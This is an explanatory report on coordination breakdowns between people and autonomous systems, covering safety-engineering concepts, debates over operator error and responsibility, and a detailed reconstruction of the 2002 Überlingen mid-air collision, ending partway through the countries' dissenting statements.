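# Coordination Breakdowns Between People and Autonomous Systems as a Safety Hazard

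## What is a human–autonomy team, and what is a coordination breakdown?

A human–autonomy team consists of at least one person and at least one autonomous system doing interdependent work towards a shared goal. An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts with some independence from moment-to-moment human command, such as a flight computer, a delivery drone or a driverless taxi. Coordination means fitting the team members' actions together in what is done, when, and on whose authority. A coordination breakdown occurs when those actions don't fit together, even if no member of the team is at fault. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment), systems engineering and robotics study these breakdowns because they can end in injury or death.

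The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a hazard analysis manual, describes a military case. Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and one pilot carried out a planned test that called for aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. The designers had programmed the weapons software to substitute a different missile whenever the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. Apparently nobody knew about the substitution rule. The pilot followed the test plan and the software worked as its designers intended, but together they launched a live missile at a friendly aircraft.

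### Automation, autonomy and partnership

That software was fairly simple, and many engineers would call it automation rather than autonomy. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) describe automation as technology that performs a narrow, well-defined task it was programmed to do. It may have some latitude within the task, but a designer or operator has already decided where and when it operates. The paper describes autonomy as technology that can make decisions independently of human control, respond to situations its designers did not foresee, and direct its own actions to some degree.

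They illustrate the difference with a pilot. The pilot treats an autopilot as part of the aircraft's controls and sets a heading the way one picks a floor in a lift. But the pilot would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on both machines, but the autopilot does a rigid job that the pilot can easily check, whereas relying on the drone means giving up control and hoping it will help when needed.

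The line between automation and autonomy is blurry. Lyons and colleagues concede that it depends partly on who is judging, since both kinds of machine run on algorithms. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines automation as a device that performs functions without continuous input from an operator, and autonomy as a system that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated. Yet the same glossary equates a fully automated task with an autonomous one. For safety, whether a machine can act before anyone tells it to probably matters more than which word fits it.

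Some researchers require much more of a machine teammate. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper on electric air taxis, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues write that it needs to scan its surroundings, analyse them, decide and learn from the results, with more autonomy than current systems have. Taken strictly, this requirement leaves hardly any human–autonomy teams to study. The looser definition at the start of this section includes flight computers and many other systems that already share dangerous work with people.

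What separates a partner from a tool, on most accounts, is interdependence. Neogi and colleagues distinguish two senses of it: one partner's task may depend on the other's task, or the team's result may have consequences for each member. Autonomy alone doesn't supply either. Lyons and colleagues mention a warehouse cart that plans its own work and steers around people without any apparent social relationship to them. A factory robot that keeps passing and positioning workpieces for a person may be less autonomous, but the two depend on each other all day. (Whether anyone should call such a machine a "teammate" is a matter of dispute.)

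### Hazards, controllers and process models

One example can explain the few terms safety engineers use for shared work. Suppose Ana and Ben have to move a piano down a loading ramp on a motorised cart. The cart measures the slope, sets its own speed and applies its own brake. Ana walks in front to watch the path, and Ben walks behind with a remote control.

A hazard is a system state that, under unfavourable conditions, leads to a loss such as death, injury or damage. For example, a piano standing unsecured on the slope is a hazard because it could roll onto Ana's foot, which would be a loss. A controller is any person or machine that can issue actions affecting the process. Ben, the cart's computer and Ana, who can kick a wedge under a wheel, are all controllers because each can act on the piano, and each gets feedback about the effect. Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a matter of controllers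 keeping a system within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft.

A controller's process model is what it takes to be true about the process, the surroundings and its partners. Ben's includes the belief that the brake is on, and the cart's consists of a few stored values for slope, weight and speed. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, observes that accidents often occur when a process model is incorrect. More can be wrong when there are several controllers, so Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, give each controller a model of its collaborators as well as of the thing it controls.

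Authority is permission to carry out an action, and responsibility is the duty to answer for its outcome. One partner can have the authority while another has the responsibility. For example, the cart has authority over the brake, but Ben must answer to the piano's owner. Neogi and colleagues call this an authority–responsibility mismatch and point out that it creates an extra task, because the responsible partner must now monitor the other.

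Monitoring can also fail to catch problems in time. Neogi and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania State University group's computer simulation of a day of drone deliveries, in which five vehicles made 60 flights. The researchers gave one vehicle a degraded battery that would eventually have left it without enough energy to finish a flight. None of the monitoring arrangements they tried detected the fault perfectly. Monitoring added to the workload, and when workload rose, the simulated team members put off monitoring until it was too late to help. A simulation can't show how real crews would behave, but this one shows that assigning someone to monitor isn't enough to ensure that faults are caught in time.

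### Joint activity and common ground

Most of the psychology of working together comes from research on people. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) builds on the linguist Herbert Clark's study of conversation. It defines an activity as joint when the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the other does, so two musicians playing the same piece in different rooms would not qualify.

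People who enter a joint activity also take on what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to support coordination. In their example, Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice's car. If the two agreed on this directly, Alice drives more slowly than usual, skips the complicated short cut, and signals before she goes her own way. If a third person arranged it, Bob may see Alice turning down side streets, conclude that she is lost, and leave. Alice then circles back to look for him.

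The compact requires partners to be predictable to each other, which includes being able to estimate reasonably well how long the other will take and how hard the job is. They must also be open to direction, so that one can redirect the other when conditions change. And they must notice and repair misunderstandings, because their common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and rely on when working together, weakens during the work. Klein and colleagues stress that partners must continually test and update their common ground, and that they need not know all the same things.

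One way of losing common ground recurred in the incidents they examined. Ana believes that Ben knows something, but he doesn't, and he doesn't realize he should, so he never asks. Ana takes his silence as confirmation. She then interprets his actions as if he knew, and the error grows until something surprising happens.

In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the Basic Compact, and that people would have to make up the difference. Machines have since become far better at conversation, but a more capable machine isn't necessarily a better partner, because it can still be hard to predict. Lyons and colleagues note that some of the most capable learning systems are also among the hardest to anticipate, such as a program playing Pac-Man that passes up nearby food to approach a hostile ghost.

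### Why coordination is more than communication

Communication is one means of coordination, but people can communicate clearly and still fail to coordinate. Klein and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which researchers gave airline crews a fuel leak in one wing. One crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would unbalance the aircraft, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. He was working hard to keep the wings level, but he was managing, and he assumed the others already knew about the leak. His honest answer misled the captain, and the crew needed another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

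People can also coordinate without speaking. A relay runner who sees a tired teammate approaching can start more slowly to take the baton sooner. This coordination depends on timing and observation, and a coach who shouted exactly when to make the exchange would only confuse the runners.

Extra messages can also do harm because people have to attend to them. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, studied a Norwegian military certification course in which operators handled up to three drones. Alerts about new detections were useful, but they sometimes overwhelmed the operators, who then missed cues or responded late. Operators also misread whether a command was an order or a suggestion from a peer, particularly when switching roles. They had received the message but lacked a shared understanding of who had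 authority.

The National Academies define coordination as managing dependencies between activities. This covers timing well enough, but Klein and colleagues find that kind of definition too narrow because it leaves out what partners do when their goals conflict. On a ramp, for example, Ben may want to finish quickly while the cart is programmed to prioritize a smooth ride, and status reports won't settle which goal should give way.

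### Four forms of breakdown

Kopeikin's 2024 MIT doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, looks for four kinds of problems between controllers, namely gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. An authority mismatch is part of how the work is arranged before anyone acts, so it makes more sense as a cause of breakdowns than as a kind of breakdown. This report instead uses a mismatch between process models as the fourth form.

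A gap is a needed action that no controller takes, often because each leaves it to another. Suppose the cart stops halfway down the ramp and Ben assumes it will set its own parking brake. The cart's program leaves the brake to the operator, so neither sets it and the piano begins to roll.

An overlap occurs when two controllers act on the same process in ways that can conflict. The cart slows for a bump while Ben, who wants to clear the ramp, holds down the forward button. Either command would be safe alone, but together they make the piano lurch. Designers sometimes want an overlap, as when a person and a robot push a box together, and the difficulty is then synchronising them.

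In a faulty transfer of authority, control passes from one partner to another too early, too late, or without the information the new holder needs. The cart's motor strains on the steepest stretch, reaches its limit and cuts out. Ben has had no sign of the strain and must now stop a moving piano. Klein and colleagues describe the same pattern in aircraft. Ice builds up on a wing and the automation compensates without visible sign, so the pilots learn of the trouble only when the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, and they take over late and unprepared.

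In a mismatch between process models, the partners act on different beliefs about the process or about each other. For example, Ben changes the cart's destination and believes the speed limit he entered earlier still applies, but the cart's program erases the limit whenever the destination changes.

Pilots can face a problem much like that last example. In a simulator study by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, which Klein and colleagues summarise, pilots programmed a landing approach with altitude limits along the route. Air traffic control then switched them to the parallel runway. When the pilots entered the change, the flight computer deleted the altitude limits, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the displays. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened. Of the 14 who noticed at some point, 12 could not recover before the aircraft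 broke the limits. A human copilot would almost certainly have known that the altitude limits still applied after the runway change.

A single accident may well involve two of these forms, because gaps, overlaps and faulty transfers concern what the partners do, while a model mismatch concerns the beliefs they act on. For example, Ben's mistaken belief about the parking brake is a model mismatch, which causes the gap.

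### Where such teams work

In 2026 people share this kind of work with machines in many fields. Airline pilots share control with autopilots and flight management computers. Robotaxi companies employ remote staff who help cars out of situations that the software can't resolve. Ships' officers work with automatic steering and collision warnings, and hospital staff work with ventilators and drug pumps that adjust their own output. One operator may oversee several drones at once, though as of 2025, according to Neogi and colleagues, the US aviation regulator was still approving such operations case by case.

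Many of these arrangements are fairly simple, with a person supervising a machine that carries out a set function. Designers are planning more complex ones. Kopeikin and colleagues examined 101 interactions between controllers in existing and proposed aerospace systems, and found that the proposed systems tended to have more team-like features, such as shared or shifting authority. They warn that the sample is not representative.

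Research settings don't match deployment very closely either. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 experimental and field studies of people working with AI. Aviation, defence, emergency response and healthcare each account for a substantial share, but so do games, where the worst outcome of a breakdown is a lost round.

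## Why is a coordination breakdown not simply an operator's error?

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, suggested that many accidents in highly automated aircraft were breakdowns in coordination between the crew and the automation. They thought that blaming either side, as people tend to do after an accident, missed something. The usual statistics seem to implicate the crew, because human performance contributed to about 70 or 75 per cent of aviation mishaps by the paper's estimate, but that share can include accidents in which coordination broke down.

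The diagnosis of a breakdown affects the remedy. An airline that blames the pilot will retrain or dismiss the pilot, and a manufacturer that blames the automation may remove some of it. If the cause was a poor fit between the pilot and the automation, neither step is sure to help.

### Where the idea came from

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial process plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) describes designers who consider the operator unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. These designers make errors of their own, and they leave the operator whatever tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of duties, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

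She argued that nobody can do this monitoring well. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them.

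Taking over is also difficult because manual skills fade without practice, and someone who has only been watching lacks a feel for what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but a person taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge showed that a division of work can set people up to fail, and she called for better methods of collaboration between people and computers, though she didn't propose coordination breakdowns as a category.

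*Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) examines the problem in the cockpit. A surprise begins when what the crew expects the automation to do no longer matches what it is set to do. The crew may have made a wrong entry, or the system may have changed mode by itself. According to Woods and Sarter, crews usually learn of the mismatch from how the aircraft behaves rather than from the displays, for instance when the aircraft flies through the altitude where they expected it to level off. By then they may have little time to recover.

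Woods and Sarter found that the risk of a coordination breakdown is greatest when the automation acts without having just been given a command, the pilots have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about its behaviour. Only the gaps in understanding concern the pilots, and even those depend on how complicated the system is and how much training the airline pays for. In ordinary flying, these breakdowns happened occasionally and mostly did no harm. A few contributed to near misses and accidents.

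Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, extends the idea to controllers of any kind, human or automated. She borrows the researcher Jacques Leplat's distinction between boundary areas, where two controllers run neighbouring processes and responsibility for the border is unclear, and overlap areas, where their control overlaps. In a boundary area at one iron and steel plant, a signal between the blast furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each was waiting for the other to repair it. This was a gap, like the unset brake on the piano ramp.

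Leplat also cited a study of the steel industry in which 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas of shared activity, although such areas made up a small part of the work. Poor coordination may not explain all of these incidents, because places where two crews meet may also have more heavy equipment on the move. The figure also doesn't come from work with autonomous machines.

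Woods and Branlat, in *Basic patterns in how adaptive systems fail* (2011), describe "working at cross-purposes", in which people in different roles each adapt sensibly to their own situation but make things worse overall. Their examples come from urban firefighting and crisis management. For example, a crew that opens a roof to let out smoke may feed air to a fire that another crew is fighting below. This can happen without any machine involved, so coordination breakdowns between people and autonomous systems look like a special case of a much older problem.

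*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents and summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They found that automation can counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to rescue a worsening situation, and that crews can be unsure who or what has authority over a function. These cases can show how such problems develop, but we can't tell from them how common the problems are.

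### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a separate category has four premises:

1. Accidents can occur although no component has failed.
2. In such accidents, the fault lies in the relation between the partners.
3. Replacing the operator would leave the fault in place.
4. The remedy therefore differs from the remedy for an operator's error.

Accidents happen even when no component fails. Leveson gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed while landing. Its legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was expected. The programmers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so the software shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their requirements. People can also contribute to an accident while meeting their requirements. Leveson mentions the operators at the Three Mile Island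 nuclear plant, who followed the instructions from their training.

However, this premise is partly true by definition. In engineering, a component fails when it doesn't meet its requirements, so a component with bad requirements can cause a disaster without failing. The lander also had no operator on board or in control of the descent. The example shows that sound components can interact dangerously, but not that people and machines do so in some special way.

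Mode errors, in which someone gives a command that would suit one setting while the device is in another, best illustrate the claim about relations. Woods and Sarter point out that a mode error takes both a user who has lost track of the setting and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different settings. Needing two contributors doesn't make the claim interesting by itself, since tripping on a stair also takes both a foot and a stair. The claim is interesting only if the person and the machine each responded appropriately to their own instructions and information, like the Navy pilot and the weapons software that together launched a live missile. Many real cases don't meet this condition. A pilot who loses track of the setting has made a mistake, even if the design made that mistake more likely.

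In the simulator study where a runway change deleted the altitude limits, only two of 18 experienced pilots recovered in time. Replacing one of the other 16 would have achieved very little, because the replacement would probably have failed too. Woods and Sarter argue more generally that neither remedial training nor removing the people involved eliminates a weakness that comes from the system's complexity.

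Still, individual skill matters greatly. Woods and Sarter found that operators' expertise usually makes up for clumsy automation, which is one reason accidents are rare. Aerospace America (2026) reports a talk by Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, who said that roughly 20 per cent of normal commercial flights involve a technical malfunction, which pilots typically handle quietly. A better pilot might well have saved a particular flight. The premise is more plausible as a claim about many crews, that equally qualified replacements would run into the same trouble about as often.

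*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) says that designers must, from the beginning, let users see what the automation is doing and will do next, and let them redirect it smoothly. Retraining a pilot provides neither of these capabilities. Woods and Sarter add that telling pilots to watch the mode indicators more closely generally doesn't work.

Treating a breakdown as a coordination problem seems to add remedies without ruling out changes to the person or the machine alone. Woods and Sarter themselves want more investment in training. Sometimes changing only the machine is enough. If engineers reprogrammed the flight computer to keep the altitude limits after a runway change, pilots wouldn't have to do anything differently. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) similarly offers its method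 for finding failures specific to the presence of an autonomous system as a complement to established human factors and system safety methods.

### Is it a hazard or a cause of hazards?

Strictly speaking, a coordination breakdown causes hazards but is not itself a hazard. On the piano ramp, the misunderstanding about the parking brake is a breakdown that leads to a hazard, the unsecured piano.

Leveson classifies coordination problems as causes of accidents. In her analysis of the 1994 shootdown of two US Army helicopters by US fighters, the hazard is mistaking a friendly aircraft for a threat and shooting at it, and confusion over who was tracking the helicopters is one of the causes. The abstract of *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, Johnson's 2017 MIT thesis, blurs this distinction by describing flawed coordination as leading to "unsafe controls (i.e. hazards)".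 In Leveson's scheme, an unsafe action leads to a hazard but is not itself one. Johnson's wording still treats flawed coordination as something that leads to a hazard. People who call coordination breakdowns a "hazard class" are using the term loosely for hazards that share a kind of cause.

The distinction matters in practice because analysts normally list the hazards first and then look for everything that could cause each one. A snapped brake cable could leave the piano unsecured as easily as a misunderstanding could. If the analysts list "Ben and the cart disagree about the brake" as a separate hazard, they count the same danger twice and may overlook the cable. They will also list many disagreements that endanger nobody, such as one about which van to load, which would only waste a few minutes.

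However, analysts who look for causes only among broken parts and individual mistakes will overlook a coordination breakdown that involves neither. Johnson wrote the thesis because existing methods gave limited guidance on coordination. Calling these breakdowns a "hazard" is imprecise, but it at least draws attention to the problem. Even without that word, they merit a separate category because they are a distinct kind of cause, worth searching for separately.

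### Didn't somebody make a mistake?

A sceptic can describe any coordination breakdown as somebody's error. The sceptic could say that Ben should have checked the brake or, if he had no reason to check it, that the cart's designer should have made the brake set automatically.

Ben is to blame only if he failed to do something required of him. If nobody told him that the brake was his job, he did not fail to do anything required. Holding him to a general duty to keep the load safe would make every accident an operator error by definition, so investigators would learn nothing from calling it one.

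Hindsight makes such errors look more obvious than they were. Woods and Sarter note that reviewers who know how an event ended tend to ask how the crew could have missed the critical information. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how people often attribute a failure to erratic individuals close to the event, conclude that the rest of the system worked as designed, and stop looking for causes.

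It is harder to argue against blaming the designer. Bainbridge counted designer errors as a major source of operating problems, and in the Navy case somebody chose the missile substitution rule and apparently nobody told the pilots. Woods and Sarter reply that replacing "pilot error" with "designer error" makes no progress, because failures have several contributors, each necessary but sufficient only together. That is a good reason not to stop at the designer, but it doesn't show that the designer made no error.

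An event can be an error, because somebody fell short of a standard, and also a coordination breakdown, because of how the danger arose. So it is often wrong to claim that nobody erred. But even when somebody did err, an investigator who records only the error will miss information needed to prevent the next accident.

### Tool or teammate?

Some critics object to the word "team". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute to two computing pioneers of the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a kind of colleague, while Douglas Engelbart saw it as a way to extend human abilities under human control.

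The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the most vocal modern defender of Engelbart's side. In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book on human-centred AI, he objects that computers are very different from human teammates and are not legally or morally responsible participants. He prefers to call human-controlled devices "tele-bots". Strategic Finance's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* reports a related warning from Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan that treating robots as peers or teammates can lead to false expectations of robot responsibility.

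Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass made a different objection in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007). They argued that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that human teams rely on, so people may distrust and reject them. Even researchers who want machines to be team players have had modest expectations. *Ten challenges for making automation a 'team player' in joint human-agent activity* (2020), a blog summary of a 2004 paper by Klein, Woods and others, quotes their view that machines might eventually join teams as a young child or a novice can.

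These objections apply more to the word than to the category. A coordination breakdown requires two controllers whose actions depend on each other, and a "controller", in Leveson's sense, need not have commitments. The cart can leave the brake off without having promised to set it. If anything, a partner with no commitments makes breakdowns more likely, because it won't notice that Ben is confused or ask him what he meant.

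Calling automation a teammate can still affect how people behave. A good human copilot who was struggling to hold the wings level would say so. Pilots who think of the automation as a colleague may expect the same warning from it and not get one. Lyons and colleagues argue that, in highly interdependent work, thinking of a machine as a teammate lets people draw on evolved habits of cooperation and makes joint action more fluid. But those habits may also produce the false expectations that Robert warns about.

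*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes a compromise modelled on how soldiers work with military dogs. The handler would treat the AI system as a teammate but stay in charge and be responsible for the outcome. According to the paper, however, AI systems are not agents, at least not yet, and some aspects of the bond with a dog probably won't carry over.

### Who answers for the outcome?

If an accident is blamed on the way people and an autonomous system interact, perhaps nobody has to answer for it, and a company facing a lawsuit might welcome that conclusion. Leveson concedes that her kind of accident model will probably not be useful in court, because it doesn't assign blame to a particular person or group. The investigation of the helicopter shootdown identified 130 factors, and the military court-martialled one officer, who was acquitted.

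A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. If Elish is right, the label "operator error" can let the people who designed the system or decided to use it escape accountability.

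Aviation rules make it easy to treat a coordination breakdown as the pilot's error. Pritchett explained in her talk that US regulations hold the pilot in command responsible for the flight however much automation is in use. The pilot can delegate authority to the machine but not responsibility for a safe outcome. In response to the argument that automation is necessary because pilot error is so common, Pritchett remarked that pilots are involved in 100 per cent of accidents because they are on the aircraft.

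*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants, of how people assign responsibility for a harmful mistake by a two-member team handling bank loans. Nothing indicated which member had caused the mistake. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI system than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. The researchers attribute this difference to participants seeing the AI as less autonomous.

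So a person who works with a machine may get more of the blame for an error, not less. The lending errors were hypothetical, though, and people might judge a fatal crash differently.

The usual reply to the accountability objection is that explaining an accident is separate from holding people to account. A court can still punish a pilot who flew drunk. An investigator who finds a coordination breakdown can also ask who divided authority between the operator and the machine, and whether that person gave the operator the means to supervise it. This reply seems right in principle, but it holds only if somebody asks those questions. If a regulator stops blaming pilots and nobody examines the manufacturer or the airline, the critics' worry is justified.

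### A test for deciding which events belong

Three questions can sort most events. An event belongs in the category if the answer to each is yes.

1. Did the outcome depend on how the actions of at least one person and at least one autonomous system fitted together?
2. Would other competent people, with the same instructions and information, often have run into the same trouble?
3. Could a change in timing, in authority, or in what the partners knew about each other have prevented it, without repairing a part or making either partner better at its own job?

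The Navy missile launch was a coordination breakdown, because any pilot following the test plan would have fired, and telling the pilots about the substitution rule would probably have prevented the launch. A drunk pilot entering the wrong altitude is not one, because competent sober pilots would rarely do the same. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander doesn't count either, since no person was sharing control of the landing.

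Answering the second question requires evidence about other people, which simulator studies can provide. The answer is clearly yes when 16 of 18 pilots get into trouble, but it would be much less clear if only three had, and there is no agreed threshold.

Some events are hard to classify. Suppose a broken sensor gives a false reading, and an accident follows because the automation acts on it and works against the crew. Repairing the sensor would have prevented the accident, but so might a clear way for the crew to overrule the automation. Or suppose an operator ignores a genuine alarm after hundreds of false ones. Most people would probably do the same, yet the operator broke an explicit rule.

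Machines that learn their behaviour from data raise a more basic difficulty, because engineers don't specify everything such a machine should do in every situation. Leveson observes that there can be no failure where nobody has specified or assumed any requirements. If a drone swerves in a way that nobody specified or ruled out, and the operator reacts badly, there may be no definite answer to whether the drone malfunctioned or whether the drone and operator each functioned properly but worked badly together.

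## What happens when a person and a machine give opposite orders?

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. An air traffic controller in Zurich had ordered the Tupolev's crew to descend, while a collision avoidance computer in their cockpit had advised them to climb. This was an overlap, since both were directing the same aircraft.

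According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed their onboard computers. They would also have missed if neither aircraft had carried such a computer and the Tupolev's crew had obeyed the air traffic controller.

### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

The computers belonged to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners carry as a last defence against collisions. Each unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and works out their distance, bearing and altitude from the replies. Every second it recalculates the time until the aircraft are closest. At cruising height, it gives a traffic advisory when about 48 seconds remain, a spoken "traffic, traffic" that prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and get ready.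 At about 35 seconds, if the aircraft are still going to pass too close, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate their resolution advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends. At Überlingen the Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so its crew received the advisory to descend. The units on these aircraft could not fly the manoeuvres themselves, and the design relied on both crews starting them within five seconds.

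TCAS works independently of the ground. The equipment could automatically send resolution advisories to air traffic control, but nobody had activated this function. The controller could learn of an advisory only if a pilot told him by radio.

### The last minute

The two aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at a right angle. The Tupolev had five people in the cockpit, including an instructor, who was in command, and a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight. For more than a minute, they had been discussing the Boeing, which they could see on their TCAS display. The Boeing had two pilots, one of whom had just left his seat for the lavatory. In Zurich, the air traffic controller had been busy with a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen.

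The BFU reconstructed what followed from flight recorders, radar and the Tupolev's TCAS memory.

| Seconds before collision | What happened | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Both TCAS units give a traffic advisory. | The air traffic controller receives no sign of it. |
| 43 | The air traffic controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. | He doesn't know that TCAS is about to intervene. |
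| 36 | He finishes speaking as the Tupolev begins to descend. TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. | TCAS has no data on his order. |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain begins to descend. | He probably hasn't registered that the Tupolev is descending too. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says to climb. The instructor replies that the air traffic controller is guiding them down. | They don't know what TCAS has advised the Boeing to do. |
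| 29 | The air traffic controller repeats his order, and the instructor acknowledges it. | The air traffic controller doesn't know about either resolution advisory. |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster, and the captain complies. | The Boeing's crew still don't know that the Tupolev is acting against its advisory. |
| 19 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft is to their right at 36,000 feet. | It is to their left and already lower. |
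| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent". | The air traffic controller doesn't hear it, because the Airbus is calling on another frequency. |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster. The copilot again says so. | The instructor is probably searching the wrong part of the sky. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. | |

The Tupolev's crew may have wavered. Six seconds after the advice to climb, the pilot flying pulled back on the control column and the descent stopped getting steeper. The BFU thinks he was adjusting his rate of descent, but he could have been reacting to TCAS or to the copilot. The second order from Zurich then cut the crew's discussion short, and two seconds after the order began, the pilot pushed the column forward again.

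### Who acted reasonably?

The BFU found that the Boeing's crew reacted correctly. They took 23 seconds to report their descent, but the captain was alone at the controls at first and the radio channel was then busy.

The air traffic controller made a serious mistake by ordering the descent a minute late. To keep the aircraft properly separated, he needed to give the order at least 103 seconds before the collision. Once he had noticed the danger, though, his order was sensible. The Tupolev was due to descend to 35,000 feet later in its flight anyway, and he repeated the order because nobody had answered. He was also unlucky, because if he had told the Boeing to descend instead, his order would have matched the one from TCAS.

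After seeing the Tupolev start to descend, the controller thought he had solved the problem and turned his attention to the Airbus. His radar updated only every 12 seconds, so the Boeing's descent would not have been clear to him until about eight seconds before the collision. But he made a plain error in giving the wrong position for the Boeing.

The Tupolev's crew were right to begin descending, since they had no other instruction at that moment. Their decision to continue is harder to defend. The BFU suggests that the instructor may have trusted air traffic control more than TCAS, doubted that TCAS could override a controller, or not known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite advice. He had taken a TCAS course but never practised using the system in a simulator. The investigators understood why the decision seemed right to him but still listed it as a cause of the accident.

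### Which order was supposed to prevail?

The rules gave the crew inconsistent guidance. The Tupolev's operations manual described obeying air traffic control as one of the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, but elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, but also included an instruction to follow its advisories when the two conflicted.

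Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, was no clearer. One ICAO document warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but it was mainly a technical specification. The document on flight procedures let pilots use their best judgement and did not cover what to do when an advisory and an air traffic controller's order arrived together.

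The BFU named two immediate causes: the air traffic controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advice of TCAS. It also named three systemic causes. Aviation authorities had introduced TCAS with incomplete and partly contradictory rules. The Swiss air navigation company had not kept its workstations staffed at night, and it had not stopped the practice of leaving one person to do all the work.

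The second air traffic controller on duty had gone to rest about 20 minutes before the collision, a practice managers had allowed for years. His colleague had to work two desks, two radio frequencies and two radar screens set to different scales. Technicians were reorganising the airspace sectors that night, which put the radar into a reduced mode without its visual collision alert. He didn't know the alert was off, and it would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision.

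The technicians had also switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup had a fault. The air traffic controller tried seven times to phone Friedrichshafen about the Airbus. Meanwhile, staff in Karlsruhe, who had seen the danger on their own radar, tried eleven times to phone him.

### Two readings of the accident

Many short accounts focus on the people involved. *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, a summary on an aviation safety site, attributes the collision to a lapse in air traffic control followed by the Tupolev crew's failure to follow TCAS. The headline of FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* is about blame, but the article also reports that ICAO's rules were ambiguous.

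This reading has considerable support. Without the air traffic controller's lapse, TCAS would not have given an advisory. The Tupolev's crew also broke a written prohibition after their copilot had questioned the descent, which makes their decision an operator error in the strict sense.

TCAS is meant to prevent collisions even when someone on the ground acts late. The air traffic controller's delay explains why the aircraft came close, but not why this last defence failed when both TCAS units were working as designed. It failed because two sources of orders had authority over the same aircraft, neither had information about what the other was ordering, and the rules did not clearly rank them. Replacing the instructor or the air traffic controller would not have fixed these problems for the next crew.

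The overlap explanation also has limits, because a second person at the desk or a working visual alert would probably have prevented the accident without any change to TCAS or its rules. The staffing and equipment problems therefore need their own remedies.

Three countries attached dissenting statements, which the BFU printed in the appendices that open with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. Each drew attention away from its own side:

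- Russia argued that its crew could not follow TCAS, because they were already at 35,500 feet and the air traffic controller had told them the other aircraft was above. It added that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision, having heard the orders to the Tupolev.
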